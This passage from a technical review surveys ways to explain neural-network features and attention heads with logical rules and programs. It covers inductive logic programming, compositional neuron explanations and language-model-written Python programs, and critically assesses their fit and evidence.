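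Such a check can help a lot. *TRANSREGEX* (Li, Li et al., 2020) translates an English description into a regex, tests it on the examples and repairs it if it fails. One description was "items with a vowel preceding a numeral at least 7 times", which doesn't make clear what must occur seven times. The first regex required at least seven repetitions of the whole pattern, so it rejected the positive example E18043699. The repair step tried small changes, moving the repeat count from one part to another, until it found a regex that required at least seven digits and fitted every example. On three datasets, this procedure found the intended regex 17 to 39 percentage points more often than translation alone.

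Since many features have no consistent description, a pipeline for describing them would have to compare several candidates and keep the one that fits best. The comparison would take almost no computation for patterns made only of symbols, once there was a rule for capitals. If the patterns included fields or contexts, a language model would have to judge every candidate on every text, and its mistakes would affect the search. Boggust and colleagues mention validation loops as a possible extension, but they tested only the explainer's first answers.

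## Logical rules and background knowledge

In a semantic regex, the evaluator decides which words belong to a field such as `[:field days of the week:]`. In inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that dates from the early 1990s, the user must write down that knowledge before the search starts, as facts about the examples, such as which tokens are numbers and which token comes before which. An algorithm then looks for logical rules that combine these facts. A computer can check every candidate rule exactly, as with an ordinary regex, but no rule can use a concept that the user left out.

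### Background knowledge, examples and hypotheses

An ILP task usually has three inputs, as Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*: background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$. The output is a hypothesis $H$, a set of logical rules such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-.$$

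The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". ILP researchers call a hypothesis complete if it implies every positive example and consistent if it implies no negative one. In other kinds of program synthesis, "consistent" means both. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds that the background knowledge $B$ alone must not imply the positive examples, since there would then be nothing to learn.

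When the task is to explain a feature, $E^+$ holds the activating examples and $E^-$ the non-activating ones. Take an invented feature that fires on the day number in a date. Someone has recorded it on the last token, T, of four short texts, in which S is the token before T:

| Text | Facts about S | Facts about T | Does the feature fire on T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | month, capital | number | yes |
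| June 3 | month, capital | number | yes |
| Room 12 | capital | number | no |
| June rain | month, capital | none | no |

These facts, together with `before(S,T)` for each text, make up $B$. The rule to find is

`fires(T) :- number(T), before(S,T), month(S).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", so the feature fires on T if T is a number and the token just before it is a month. Each of the four parts, including `fires(T)`, is a literal, and the whole rule is a clause. `number`, `month` and `before` are predicates. A hypothesis may contain several clauses, and the feature fires if at least one of them applies.

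### Generality between rules

ILP algorithms save work by comparing how general rules are. One rule is more general than another if it implies everything that the other implies. Checking this directly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in all cases, so most systems use a test based on the form of the rules. Clause $C$ subsumes clause $D$ if some replacement $\theta$ of $C$'s variables turns every literal of $C$ into a literal of $D$:

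$$C\theta \subseteq D$$

For example, `fires(X) :- number(X).` subsumes the date rule, because replacing X with T gives two of the date rule's four literals. Removing a condition from a rule makes it more general. An algorithm can always determine whether one clause subsumes another, although the check can be slow for long clauses.

Some systems work upwards from the examples by computing a least general generalisation, the most specific rule that covers two given examples. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the inverse of unification, an operation that fills in variables to make two expressions equal. The calculation begins with everything known about "March 12" and "June 3". It pairs up literals that have the same predicate and replaces the differing tokens with variables, always using the same variable for the same pair. "12" and "3" become T, and "March" and "June" become S, which gives

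`fires(T) :- number(T), before(S,T), month(S), capital(S).`

This rule rejects "Room 12" and "June rain" even though the calculation never used them. But it has an unnecessary condition, so it would wrongly predict that the feature does not activate on "march 12" in lowercase text. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) reports that bottom-up systems of this kind are typically fast but tend to produce unnecessarily long hypotheses. Top-down systems start from a very general rule and add conditions, and they can waste time on rules that cover none of the examples.

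### Learning from failures

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents Popper, a system that generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and turns any failure into a constraint on later hypotheses. If a hypothesis misses a positive example, it is too specific, so Popper also rules out every version with added conditions. If it covers a negative example, it is too general, so Popper also rules out every version with conditions removed or clauses added. *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) traces this loop to counterexample-guided synthesis.

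Cropper and Morel demonstrate the method on the task of finding the last letter of a word. The positive examples are *a* for *laura* and *e* for *penelope*; the negative examples are *m* for *emma* and *e* for *james*. "Take the first letter" gets both positive examples wrong, so Popper discards it along with every version that adds conditions. "Take the second letter" happens to get both right, but it returns *m* for *emma*, so Popper discards it along with every program that adds alternatives to it. Without the *emma* example, Popper would have accepted this program. The next candidate, which reverses the word and takes the first letter, fits all four examples, so Popper stops after testing three of the eight hypotheses in the space.

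The same method finds the date rule. Suppose a rule may have up to three conditions: `before(S,T)`, and any of `number`, `month` and `capital` applied to T or, if `before(S,T)` is present, to S. There are 29 such rules. A search from the shortest upwards could go as follows, with 1 for a predicted firing:

| Conditions | March 12 | June 3 | Room 12 | June rain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
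| number(T) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | too general |
| month(T) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too specific |
| capital(T) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too specific |
| before(S,T) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | too general |
| before(S,T), number(T) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | too general |
| before(S,T), number(S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too specific |
| before(S,T), month(S) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | too general |
| before(S,T), capital(S) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | too general |
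| before(S,T), number(T), capital(S) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | too general |
| before(S,T), number(T), month(S) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fits |

The three rules marked "too specific" eliminate 18 longer rules that contain the same conditions. Short failures are the most useful for this, as *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) points out, because more hypotheses contain them. If a solution exists, Popper always returns one with the fewest literals. Cropper and Morel tested it on spaces of up to about $10^{16}$ rules.

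### Trading errors against length

The first version of Popper required a program to fit the examples perfectly, which is rarely possible with activation data. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature also fires weakly on many tokens that are not Arabic. A search that accepted no errors would have to add clause after clause to cover those tokens.

Suppose the date feature has ten texts of each of the four kinds, plus one stray activation just above the threshold on the word "Table" at the start of a text. The only way to fit all 41 texts with the available predicates is to add a second clause, `fires(T) :- capital(T).`, which predicts that the feature fires on every capitalised word. A common remedy is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest total cost:

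$$\text{cost}(H) = \text{errors}(H) + \text{literals}(H)$$

| Hypothesis | Errors | Literals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (the feature never fires) | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Any number | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Number after a month | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Number after a month, or any capitalised word | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The search picks the date rule, which has the lower score, and leaves "Table" unexplained. If the feature fired on three such capitalised words, the date rule would score 7 and the two-clause hypothesis would still score 6, so the search would keep the second clause. That is reasonable, because three cases might suggest that the feature is polysemantic. With very little data, however, the formula favours an empty hypothesis, which scores 2 on the original four texts, while the correct rule scores 4.

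This is a simple form of the minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis with the shortest combined description of the rules and their errors. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts Popper to imperfect data. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) takes a related approach, measuring the length of a message that encodes both the program and the examples. The method penalises overly general rules, so it can learn from very unbalanced data or from positive examples alone, both of which are common with features. In the paper's experiments, it predicted more accurately than an existing description-length method overall and about as well on noisy data.

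### Compositional explanations of neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) applied a similar search to real neurons, mainly the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The background knowledge came from a dataset of images whose pixels people had labelled with 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. Each concept therefore has a mask, the set of pixels it applies to, and each unit has a mask made up of the pixels where its activation is in the top 0.5%.

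An earlier method, Network Dissection, labels a unit with the single concept whose mask has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with the unit's own. Mu and Andreas also allowed formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Trying them all is impossible, since there are more than a billion ways to choose even three concepts in order. They used beam search instead, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each with every concept, and again keeps the ten best. For one unit, the scores developed like this:

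| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Beam search is fast but may miss the best formula. If two concepts fit the unit well only in combination, both may score too low on their own to stay among the ten formulas the search keeps. The formulas also cannot express relations, such as one object being above another. Mu and Andreas left relations for future work.

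Longer formulas described the units better. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and improved little beyond that. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields.

But 0.099 is still low, equivalent to an F1 score of 0.18. Part of the gain may also come from overfitting, because the scores are computed on the same images used for the search, and raising the length limit only adds candidates to choose from.

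The formulas helped distinguish units with a coherent meaning from polysemantic ones. Mu and Andreas read the explanations of 128 units and judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, as in "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

They also studied a language model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Here the concepts were common words, parts of speech, and the degree of overlap between the sentences. Many neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the hypothesis contains "nobody". The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was on inputs that activated the neuron (correlation −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive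 (0.31).

### The copy-paste test

A description found by search may fit the dataset but be useless for predicting the model's behaviour. Mu and Andreas tested their descriptions by editing inputs by hand to activate or silence a neuron and checking whether the model's answer changed as expected. They chose neurons in the last layer before the output, where the connection weights show which answers each neuron supports.

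One neuron that supports the answer "swimming hole" fires on water that is not blue. Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the classifier's answer to "grotto". The same edit also caused errors in several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests that the training data encouraged the shortcut. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the original network.

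The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". It neither implies nor contradicts the altered hypothesis "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", but the language model classified this pair as a contradiction, as expected from its "nobody" neuron.

These edits test a consequence of the formula that the search never measured, which makes them better evidence than IoU. But they are selected cases, so they do not show how often such a formula leads to a successful edit.

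### Concept induction

Concept induction replaces pixel masks with a knowledge base about whole images. It searches for expressions in description logic, a formal language for defining classes. An expression can combine classes with "and", "or" and "not", or require that a thing be related to a member of a class, as in "an image that contains a building". The knowledge base can also include a hierarchy of classes. If it records that all tennis courts and baseball fields are sports fields, a search can use the single class "sports field" instead of the list of concepts that Mu and Andreas needed.

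*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) summarises the earlier work on neurons. Those studies used strongly activating images as positive examples and weakly activating ones as negative examples, and searched for a class expression that separated the two. To confirm an expression, the researchers retrieved new images that matched it and checked whether the neuron responded. The background knowledge consisted of objects that people had labelled in the images, so the expressions could describe which objects a neuron responded to but not which visual properties.

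The 2026 study uses visual properties instead. The researchers already knew that some classifiers of crops, weeds and plant diseases can often give the right answer from a small patch of background, and they wanted to know what the neurons respond to in such patches. They tested four network architectures on five image datasets. From each image they took patches of 20 by 20 pixels at five positions. They used software to measure 338 properties of each patch, including edges, texture and shape, and divided each property's range into intervals. A rule might then be that a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

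For each neuron, patches with at least 80% of its maximum activation were positive examples, and patches with a non-zero activation of up to 20% were negative. The team left out patches in between and those with zero activation. This gives the search a cleaner contrast, but the rules never have to fit moderate activations.

The search used 70% of the images, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 30%. A rule passed if patches that matched it activated the neuron more strongly than other patches, with $p < 0.05$ and an effect size (Cliff's delta) of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is a signed version of the clarity score, apart from how it handles ties, so 0.33 means that the matching patch has the higher activation in about two thirds of pairs of matching and non-matching patches.

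| Stage | Combinations of a neuron and a family of properties |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 105,000 |
| Search returned a rule | 77,027 |
| Rule was testable on the held-out images | 48,013 |
| Rule passed | 13,164 |

The 13,164 rules that passed were 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all attempts. If every rule were worthless, about 2,400 would reach $p < 0.05$ by chance, so most of those that passed probably reflect a real association. But the test is lenient, since a rule can pass even if it predicts individual activations poorly.

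The pass rate was highest in the middle layers (40.2%) and fell to 12.0% in the deepest ones. It also varied by dataset, but not in line with how much the classifiers relied on background. The sugarcane dataset, with moderate reliance, had the highest rate at 40.5%, and the cassava dataset, with high reliance, had the lowest at 19.2%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that a network's reliance on background is separate from whether its neurons can be described.

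### Rules for a unit and rules for a whole model

ILP can also describe a model's final outputs without looking inside it. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, or whether the preference was uncertain. They then ran each network on sampled pairs of recipes and gave its predictions to ILASP, an ILP system that can learn rules with penalties attached. In a typical result, containing meat or vegetables lowered a recipe's penalty and stewing raised it, and the recipe with the lower total penalty was the predicted favourite.

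Rules meant to cover all recipes matched the network's output about 70% of the time, but their precision and recall were only about 35% to 50%. Rules for a small neighbourhood around one pair of recipes matched it in about 85% of cases, and in 98% when the neighbourhood was very small. But in a neighbourhood that small, the network may give the same answer for over 90% of pairs, so even a constant answer would score well. In 5% to 10% of the local cases, ILASP returned no rules at all. It adds the length of the rules to the penalties for the examples they miss, so an empty hypothesis can score best, as it did on the four date texts.

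Such rules describe a network's answers rather than what a feature represents. A network's answers may follow the rule "prefers meat" even though no single unit represents meat. A unit may also fire on exactly the recipes that contain meat but have almost no effect on the answer. Mu and Andreas could connect their formulas to the model's answers only because the neurons they studied fed directly into the output.

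### When the vocabulary lacks a concept

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that a missing predicate can make the right rule impossible to write. If the user in the date example had not supplied `month`, the facts about "March 12" and "Room 12" would be identical, and no rule could separate them. If "Room 12" were also missing from the data, the search would return "any number", a false rule that fits every example. Supplying the individual words as predicates would allow the rule "a number after *March* or *June*", which is correct for those months but fails on "August 9".

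Real neurons show the same problem. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures suggest that it detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A reader who saw only the formula might think the unit is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the lack of an explanation as proof that a model does not represent a concept.

In the agricultural study, 7,759 searches using Zernike moments, which describe shape, returned a result, and in every case the result was only "Thing", the class that contains everything. The low pass rate in deep layers may also be due more to the vocabulary than to the neurons. Edge and texture measurements suit the early stages of image processing, whereas deeper layers are thought to respond to more abstract patterns. The researchers tested the properties with the highest pass rates, edges and Gabor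 textures, only in the middle layers, so the comparison between layers partly reflects which properties they tested where. The pass rate for Tamura texture, which they tested at all three depths, still fell from 55.2% to 33.6%, so the choice of properties does not explain the whole decline.

Adding every conceivable predicate would greatly increase the number of possible rules. With 30 one-place predicates instead of three, the date example would have 6,356 possible rules of up to three conditions instead of 29. Cropper and Dumančić report that too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse in practice, and that choosing the right amount still depends heavily on human experts.

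One reply is predicate invention, in which the system defines new predicates for itself. Cropper and colleagues describe how the ILP system Metagol learns to drop the first three items of a list when it has only `tail`, which drops one:

`f(A,B) :- tail(A,C), inv1(C,B).`
`inv1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).`

Metagol invented `inv1`, which drops two items, and could reuse it in later tasks. Another system groups similar items in the background knowledge and turns each group into a predicate. If the background knowledge included the contexts in which words occur, such a system might group the names of the months. But most systems that invent predicates need detailed guidance from the user, such as templates for the permitted rules. An invented predicate also only combines the supplied facts, so it could not separate "March 12" from "Room 12" if those facts were the same for both.

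A trained model can add information that the user did not provide. Mu and Andreas did this on a small scale with an operator called NEIGHBORS, which takes a word and matches any of the five words closest to it in a table of word meanings learned from text, so one formula could refer to words like "couch" as a group. Researchers could also ask a language model whether each token is a month, add the answers to $B$, and then run the search as before.

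Dalal and colleagues object that labels from such models inherit the models' lack of transparency. The objection is weaker for single predicates than for complete descriptions. Someone can check a stored list of months against a calendar, and any rule that uses the list will always give the same prediction for the same input. The answers for a predicate like "sarcastic" are harder to check, and any mistakes would count against a correct rule. The user, or another model, must also think to ask about months or vertical rails.

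## Programs written by language models

In the date example, no rule could mention months until someone had supplied the predicate `month`. A language model can list the months without being given that predicate. Given "March 12" and "June 3" as activating texts and "Room 12" as a non-activating one, it could write the condition `previous in MONTHS and token.isdigit()` and define `MONTHS` as all twelve months, including the ten that never appeared in the examples. The program would therefore also classify "August 9" correctly.

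### Proposal and test

In systems that use language models this way, software summarises a component's activations on some texts, the language model writes a program from the summary, and the software tests the program on other texts. The largest errors then go into a new prompt for a revised program. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeat this loop many times, with the language model altering programs from earlier rounds. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) credits them with establishing this evolutionary version of the method.

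AlphaRegex and Popper are both roughly forms of enumerative search, which *Narcissus* (2026) defines as building programs from a grammar and testing each complete one until one passes. In a small language, such a search can try every program up to some size, and if none fits, then none of that size or smaller exists. But when a language model fails to find a program, there may still be a good one that it never proposed.

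The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size. If each position in a program could hold any of 50 words or symbols, there would be about $10^{34}$ sequences of length 20, and most useful Python functions are longer than that. AlphaRegex discards unfinished expressions early, but this method doesn't generally work for Python, because Python programs can contain loops and call outside libraries.

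Language models and enumerative search can also work together. *Narcissus* uses a language model's proposals to decide which candidates an enumerative search should try first. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies wrong answers to grid puzzles by people and language models. A language model edits a correct solution program to produce a particular wrong answer, and software runs the edited program to check whether it does. The study also enumerates every program that is one change away from the correct solution.

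### Earlier programs for neural networks

In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining individual predictions of any classifier with short programs. They made random variations of one input, ran the classifier on them, and looked for the program with the highest F1 score, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The programs could use logic, arithmetic and if-then-else, but not loops or variables, and their expression trees were limited to fewer than eight nodes. They searched by simulated annealing, which grew, shrank or replaced parts of a program at random, with no prior information about which programs were plausible. One explanation of a hospital readmission prediction was almost correct but did not check whether the patient was alive.

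Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, used the network's internal states as well as its answers. Their system, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task and simplifies its weights. It then looks for clusters in the hidden states, the numbers the network passes from one step to the next. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states form four clusters, which MIPS treats as two bits, the output and the carry. It tries all 24 ways of assigning the clusters to the four pairs of bit values and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This turns the network into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them in Python.

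MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, working from numerical examples, solved 30. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, and only GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date, solved another 11. Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they note that the benchmark could show that MIPS complements a language model but not that it outperforms one.

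MIPS relies on hidden states forming neat clusters, which is less likely in large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Two projects extract code from small transformers, though neither infers a program from examples alone. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from ordinary small models trained on algorithmic tasks and translates their weights into RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's.

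### What an attention head computes

Hayes, Li and Andreas applied proposal and test to the attention heads of four pretrained language models. For each token in a text, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. It then blends information from those tokens in these proportions. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The weights for a text of $n$ tokens form an $n \times n$ matrix

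$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold numbers that the head computes from the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of each token's list in them, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. The program therefore has to predict a whole matrix, not a yes or a no.

An invented head might have these weights on "Lily saw a dog":

| Token | to *Lily* | to *saw* | to *a* | to *dog* |
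|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lily* | 1 | | | |
| *saw* | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| *dog* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each token attends mainly to the one before it, so a first attempt at a program could be:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1
    return A
```

The programs can also use grammar. An early version of the project, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments* (Hayes, Andreas and Li), includes one that links each word to its grammatical dependents and another that attends to upcoming punctuation.

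### From attention weights to Python

Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept the largest 2.5%. The prompt lists these as token pairs in four bands, from high to low weight. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, almost every pair is a token attending to itself with a weight above 0.96. The lowest band contains a few exceptions, such as a weight of 0.022 from a full stop to an earlier exclamation mark.

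The language model receives a prompt of about 4,000 tokens with instructions to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the matrix. The prompt includes a warning that the function will run on new sentences, and hints to look for positional patterns (such as attending to the previous or first token), syntactic patterns, and mixtures of the two. These hints probably steer the model away from other kinds of pattern. The function may use the language-analysis libraries spaCy and NLTK, which play the role of background knowledge in ILP.

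Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs. Software ran each one and compared its matrices with the real ones using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical. Programs that failed to run received the worst possible score. Claude then refined the best candidate once, using the real and predicted weights for the texts on which it scored best and worst.

For the invented head, this feedback would show that "a" and "dog" also attend to "Lily", the first token. The revision might replace the line inside the loop with two:

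```python
        A[i, i - 1] += 0.8
        A[i, 0] += 0.2
```

The library contains 1,664 programs, one for every head in the four models, and cost about $150, or 9 cents per head. The programs were selected from fewer than 4,000 candidates, or little more than two per head, so there was hardly any search in the usual sense.

### How well the programs fit

To report the fit, Hayes and colleagues use a version of intersection over union that works for weights. If $\hat{A}$ is the predicted matrix, then

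$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Every row of both matrices sums to one, so $\text{IoU} = s/(2 - s)$, where $s$ is the share of the attention that the program puts in the right place. In the example, the first program puts 80% in the right place and has an IoU of 0.67, and the revised one puts 90% there and has an IoU of 0.82. A program that sends all its attention to the first token still gets 0.40, partly because any valid program gets the row for "Lily" right, since "Lily" can attend only to itself.

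The paper's average scores conflict. The main text gives higher figures than the appendix for what appears to be the same quantity, the mean IoU of the best program in the library for each head:

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head (appendix) | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
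| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | | | 0.79 |

The main text also ranks Llama-3.2-3B highest, but the appendix describes its scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with high-confidence matches in GPT-2. The averages are therefore only a rough guide. The best programs clearly beat random and uniform attention in every model. The fourth model, BERT-base, was the hardest to fit. Its tokens can attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns.

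Hayes and colleagues suggest that programs fit larger models better because each head has a narrower function. Another possible reason is that larger models have more candidate programs. In the appendix, the fit of the programs written for each head fell from 0.46 in GPT-2 to 0.28 in TinyLlama. Only the best-program score rose, and the best program was chosen from 704 for TinyLlama, compared with 144 for GPT-2. The best of a larger set tends to score higher even if the heads are no simpler.

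### The best program usually came from another head

The best program for 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) was one that Claude had written for a different head. The same was true of 703 of TinyLlama's 704 heads (99.9%). Random pairing would have matched about one head in each model with its own program. The actual numbers were six in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama, so a program written from a head's own data was hardly any more likely to be the best match for that head.

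Many heads in a model do nearly the same thing, which may be part of the explanation. Several almost identical programs may fit each head, and it matters little which one is selected. But near-duplicates cannot account for the gap between 0.28 and 0.67 in TinyLlama. Claude's program for a given head often described it poorly, and comparing programs across the library turned up a much better one.

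How accurately a program predicts a head's attention on new texts doesn't depend on which head Claude was studying when it wrote the program. But the program's origin affects how far a reader can trust its docstring, a comment saying what the code is for. Hayes and colleagues grouped the programs into six categories by their docstrings.

Suppose Claude writes a function that links verbs to their subjects and sends all other attention to the first token. The function could be the best match for a head that nearly always attends to the first token and has nothing to do with verbs. The docstring would describe a grammatical role that the head doesn't have. Anyone using the library should check which parts of the code contribute to the fit.

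Preferring simpler programs would help. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write Python programs that model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It treats the programs as "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data", and it interprets the simplest program that fits well instead of the one that fits best. In the example above, a program without the clause about verbs would fit about as well, so this rule would select it.

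### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the models still worked with programs in place of heads. While the model runs, the program's matrix replaces the head's attention weights. The head still computes what information to take from each token, so the program determines only where the information comes from. The team started with the heads that the programs fit best.

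Replacing as many as 25% of the heads with programs raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by only 16%. In TinyLlama, replacing just 5% of the heads with a simple positional baseline raised it by more than 1,000%. In all the models, programs that fit better, as measured by IoU, caused smaller rises in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9. The texts used to measure perplexity came from TinyStories, the same source as the examples in the prompts.

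In a related test on a different part of the computation, McCoy (2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*) replaced the process that produces a network's internal representations with an equation built from symbols. The network's behaviour remained largely the same.

Hayes and colleagues also tried other kinds of text, using six sets of multiple-choice questions on science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy. But each test had only 200 questions, so they could have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

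For comparison, the team replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category. With 25% of its heads replaced this way, Llama-3.2-3B scored 25.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 48.3% on PIQA, which covers everyday physics. Guessing would score about 25% and 50%. The choice of program matters, even though the categories overlapped more than the team's criterion allowed.

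This is a low bar, however. A wrong program fails to do the head's job and can also feed misleading information into the rest of the model. A bad program could therefore do harm even when it controls a head that otherwise contributes nothing.

### First-token heads and deletion

Many of the best-fitted heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's representation doesn't depend on the rest of the text. A head that puts all its weight there adds the same information at every position. Such a head does almost nothing, and deleting it may barely affect the model's performance.

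"Attends to the first token" is then an accurate description, and knowing that a head is mostly idle is useful. But a program may score highly and still miss the head's real function. Suppose a head attends only to the first token in 95% of cases and links a pronoun to the name it refers to in the other 5%. A program that always chooses the first token would have an IoU of 0.90 but miss the link between pronouns and names. Hayes and colleagues warn that some heads in their first-token group occasionally perform another function. They also acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that small gains in accuracy after a few replacements may resemble the effect of pruning (deleting) heads.

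Comparing a program with deletion is a stricter test, because it credits the program only with performance that deletion would lose. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, made this comparison with patterns even simpler than Python programs. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, they replaced the weights of 25% of its heads with fixed patterns that depended only on position, choosing heads whose attention varied little between texts. After the remaining training, perplexity was 0.77% higher than in an ordinary model. This isn't comparable with the 16% above, because the rest of the network had time to adapt.

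After training on the same amount of data, fixed patterns gave lower perplexity than deleting the same heads, so patterns that ignore the words can still be useful. But deleting a different set of heads, chosen by their estimated effect on the model's errors, did better than the fixed patterns. Replacing up to 25% of the heads with randomly drawn positional patterns was only slightly worse than using patterns fitted to the heads. The small loss in performance from replacing a quarter of a model's heads is therefore weak evidence that the replacements are good explanations. Stronger evidence would come from heads that a program can replace with little loss in performance, but whose deletion causes a large loss.

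### Code for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Recent explainers for neurons and SAE features still tend to write sentences, as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) does for SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), agents run Python code to test and refine hypotheses about SAE features, but they state the hypotheses in words.

Some of these sentences would be easy to turn into code. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives several explanations for one polysemantic neuron. One is the "#" that begins a Python comment, and another is the plus sign that marks an added line in a record of code changes. A few lines of code could detect either. A third is code with syntactic or logical flaws. A program can find syntax errors by trying to parse the code, but deciding whether the logic is wrong requires knowing what the code was meant to do.

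*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reported similarly mixed results for features in attention layers. Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but others were hard to describe with concise rules. Attention heads may be unusually easy to describe in code because many depend on position or grammar, which existing software can calculate, whereas many SAE features depend on meaning.

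Cost is another obstacle. At 9 cents each, programs for a million features would cost about $90,000, compared with the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for English labels. Trying existing programs on each new feature before asking a language model to write another could save money. This worked well for attention heads because so many of them behave alike, but it would help less with SAE features if each one stands for a different property, as researchers hope.

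## When examples leave the description open

Whether a person, a search algorithm or a language model writes a program for a feature, other programs often fit the same examples equally well. The version space is the set of all programs that fit. A new example can remove programs from this set but cannot add any. The description is underdetermined as long as programs in the version space give different outputs for unseen inputs.

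The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in the 1970s, along with a way to keep track of them by storing only the most specific and the most general programs. Any program between these limits also fits the examples, because it matches everything the specific one matches and nothing the general one rejects. In the six-rule example, after the activating word *can't*, the limits are R1 (exactly "can't") and R6 (any word).

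Suppose R1 is the true rule. Adding the non-activating word *table* removes only R6. This leaves R1 to R5, of which R3 (starts with lower-case "can") and R5 (any negated verb) are the most general. Nearly every word in a dictionary would also remove only R6, so a thousand random words could easily leave the same five rules. The near miss *CAN'T* would remove R2, R5 and R6 at once.

### Three kinds of agreement

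Two programs that fit the same examples may agree on every possible input, on all natural text, or only on the examples collected so far. More natural text can distinguish them only in the last case.

| Where the programs agree | Example | What can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | The regex `.*n't` and the Python test `word.endswith("n't")` | Nothing |
| All natural text, but not every possible input | "Ends in *n't*" and "ends in *n't* and has fewer than 100 characters" | An artificial input |
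| The examples so far, but not all natural text | R1 and R2, when every example is in lower case | More natural text |

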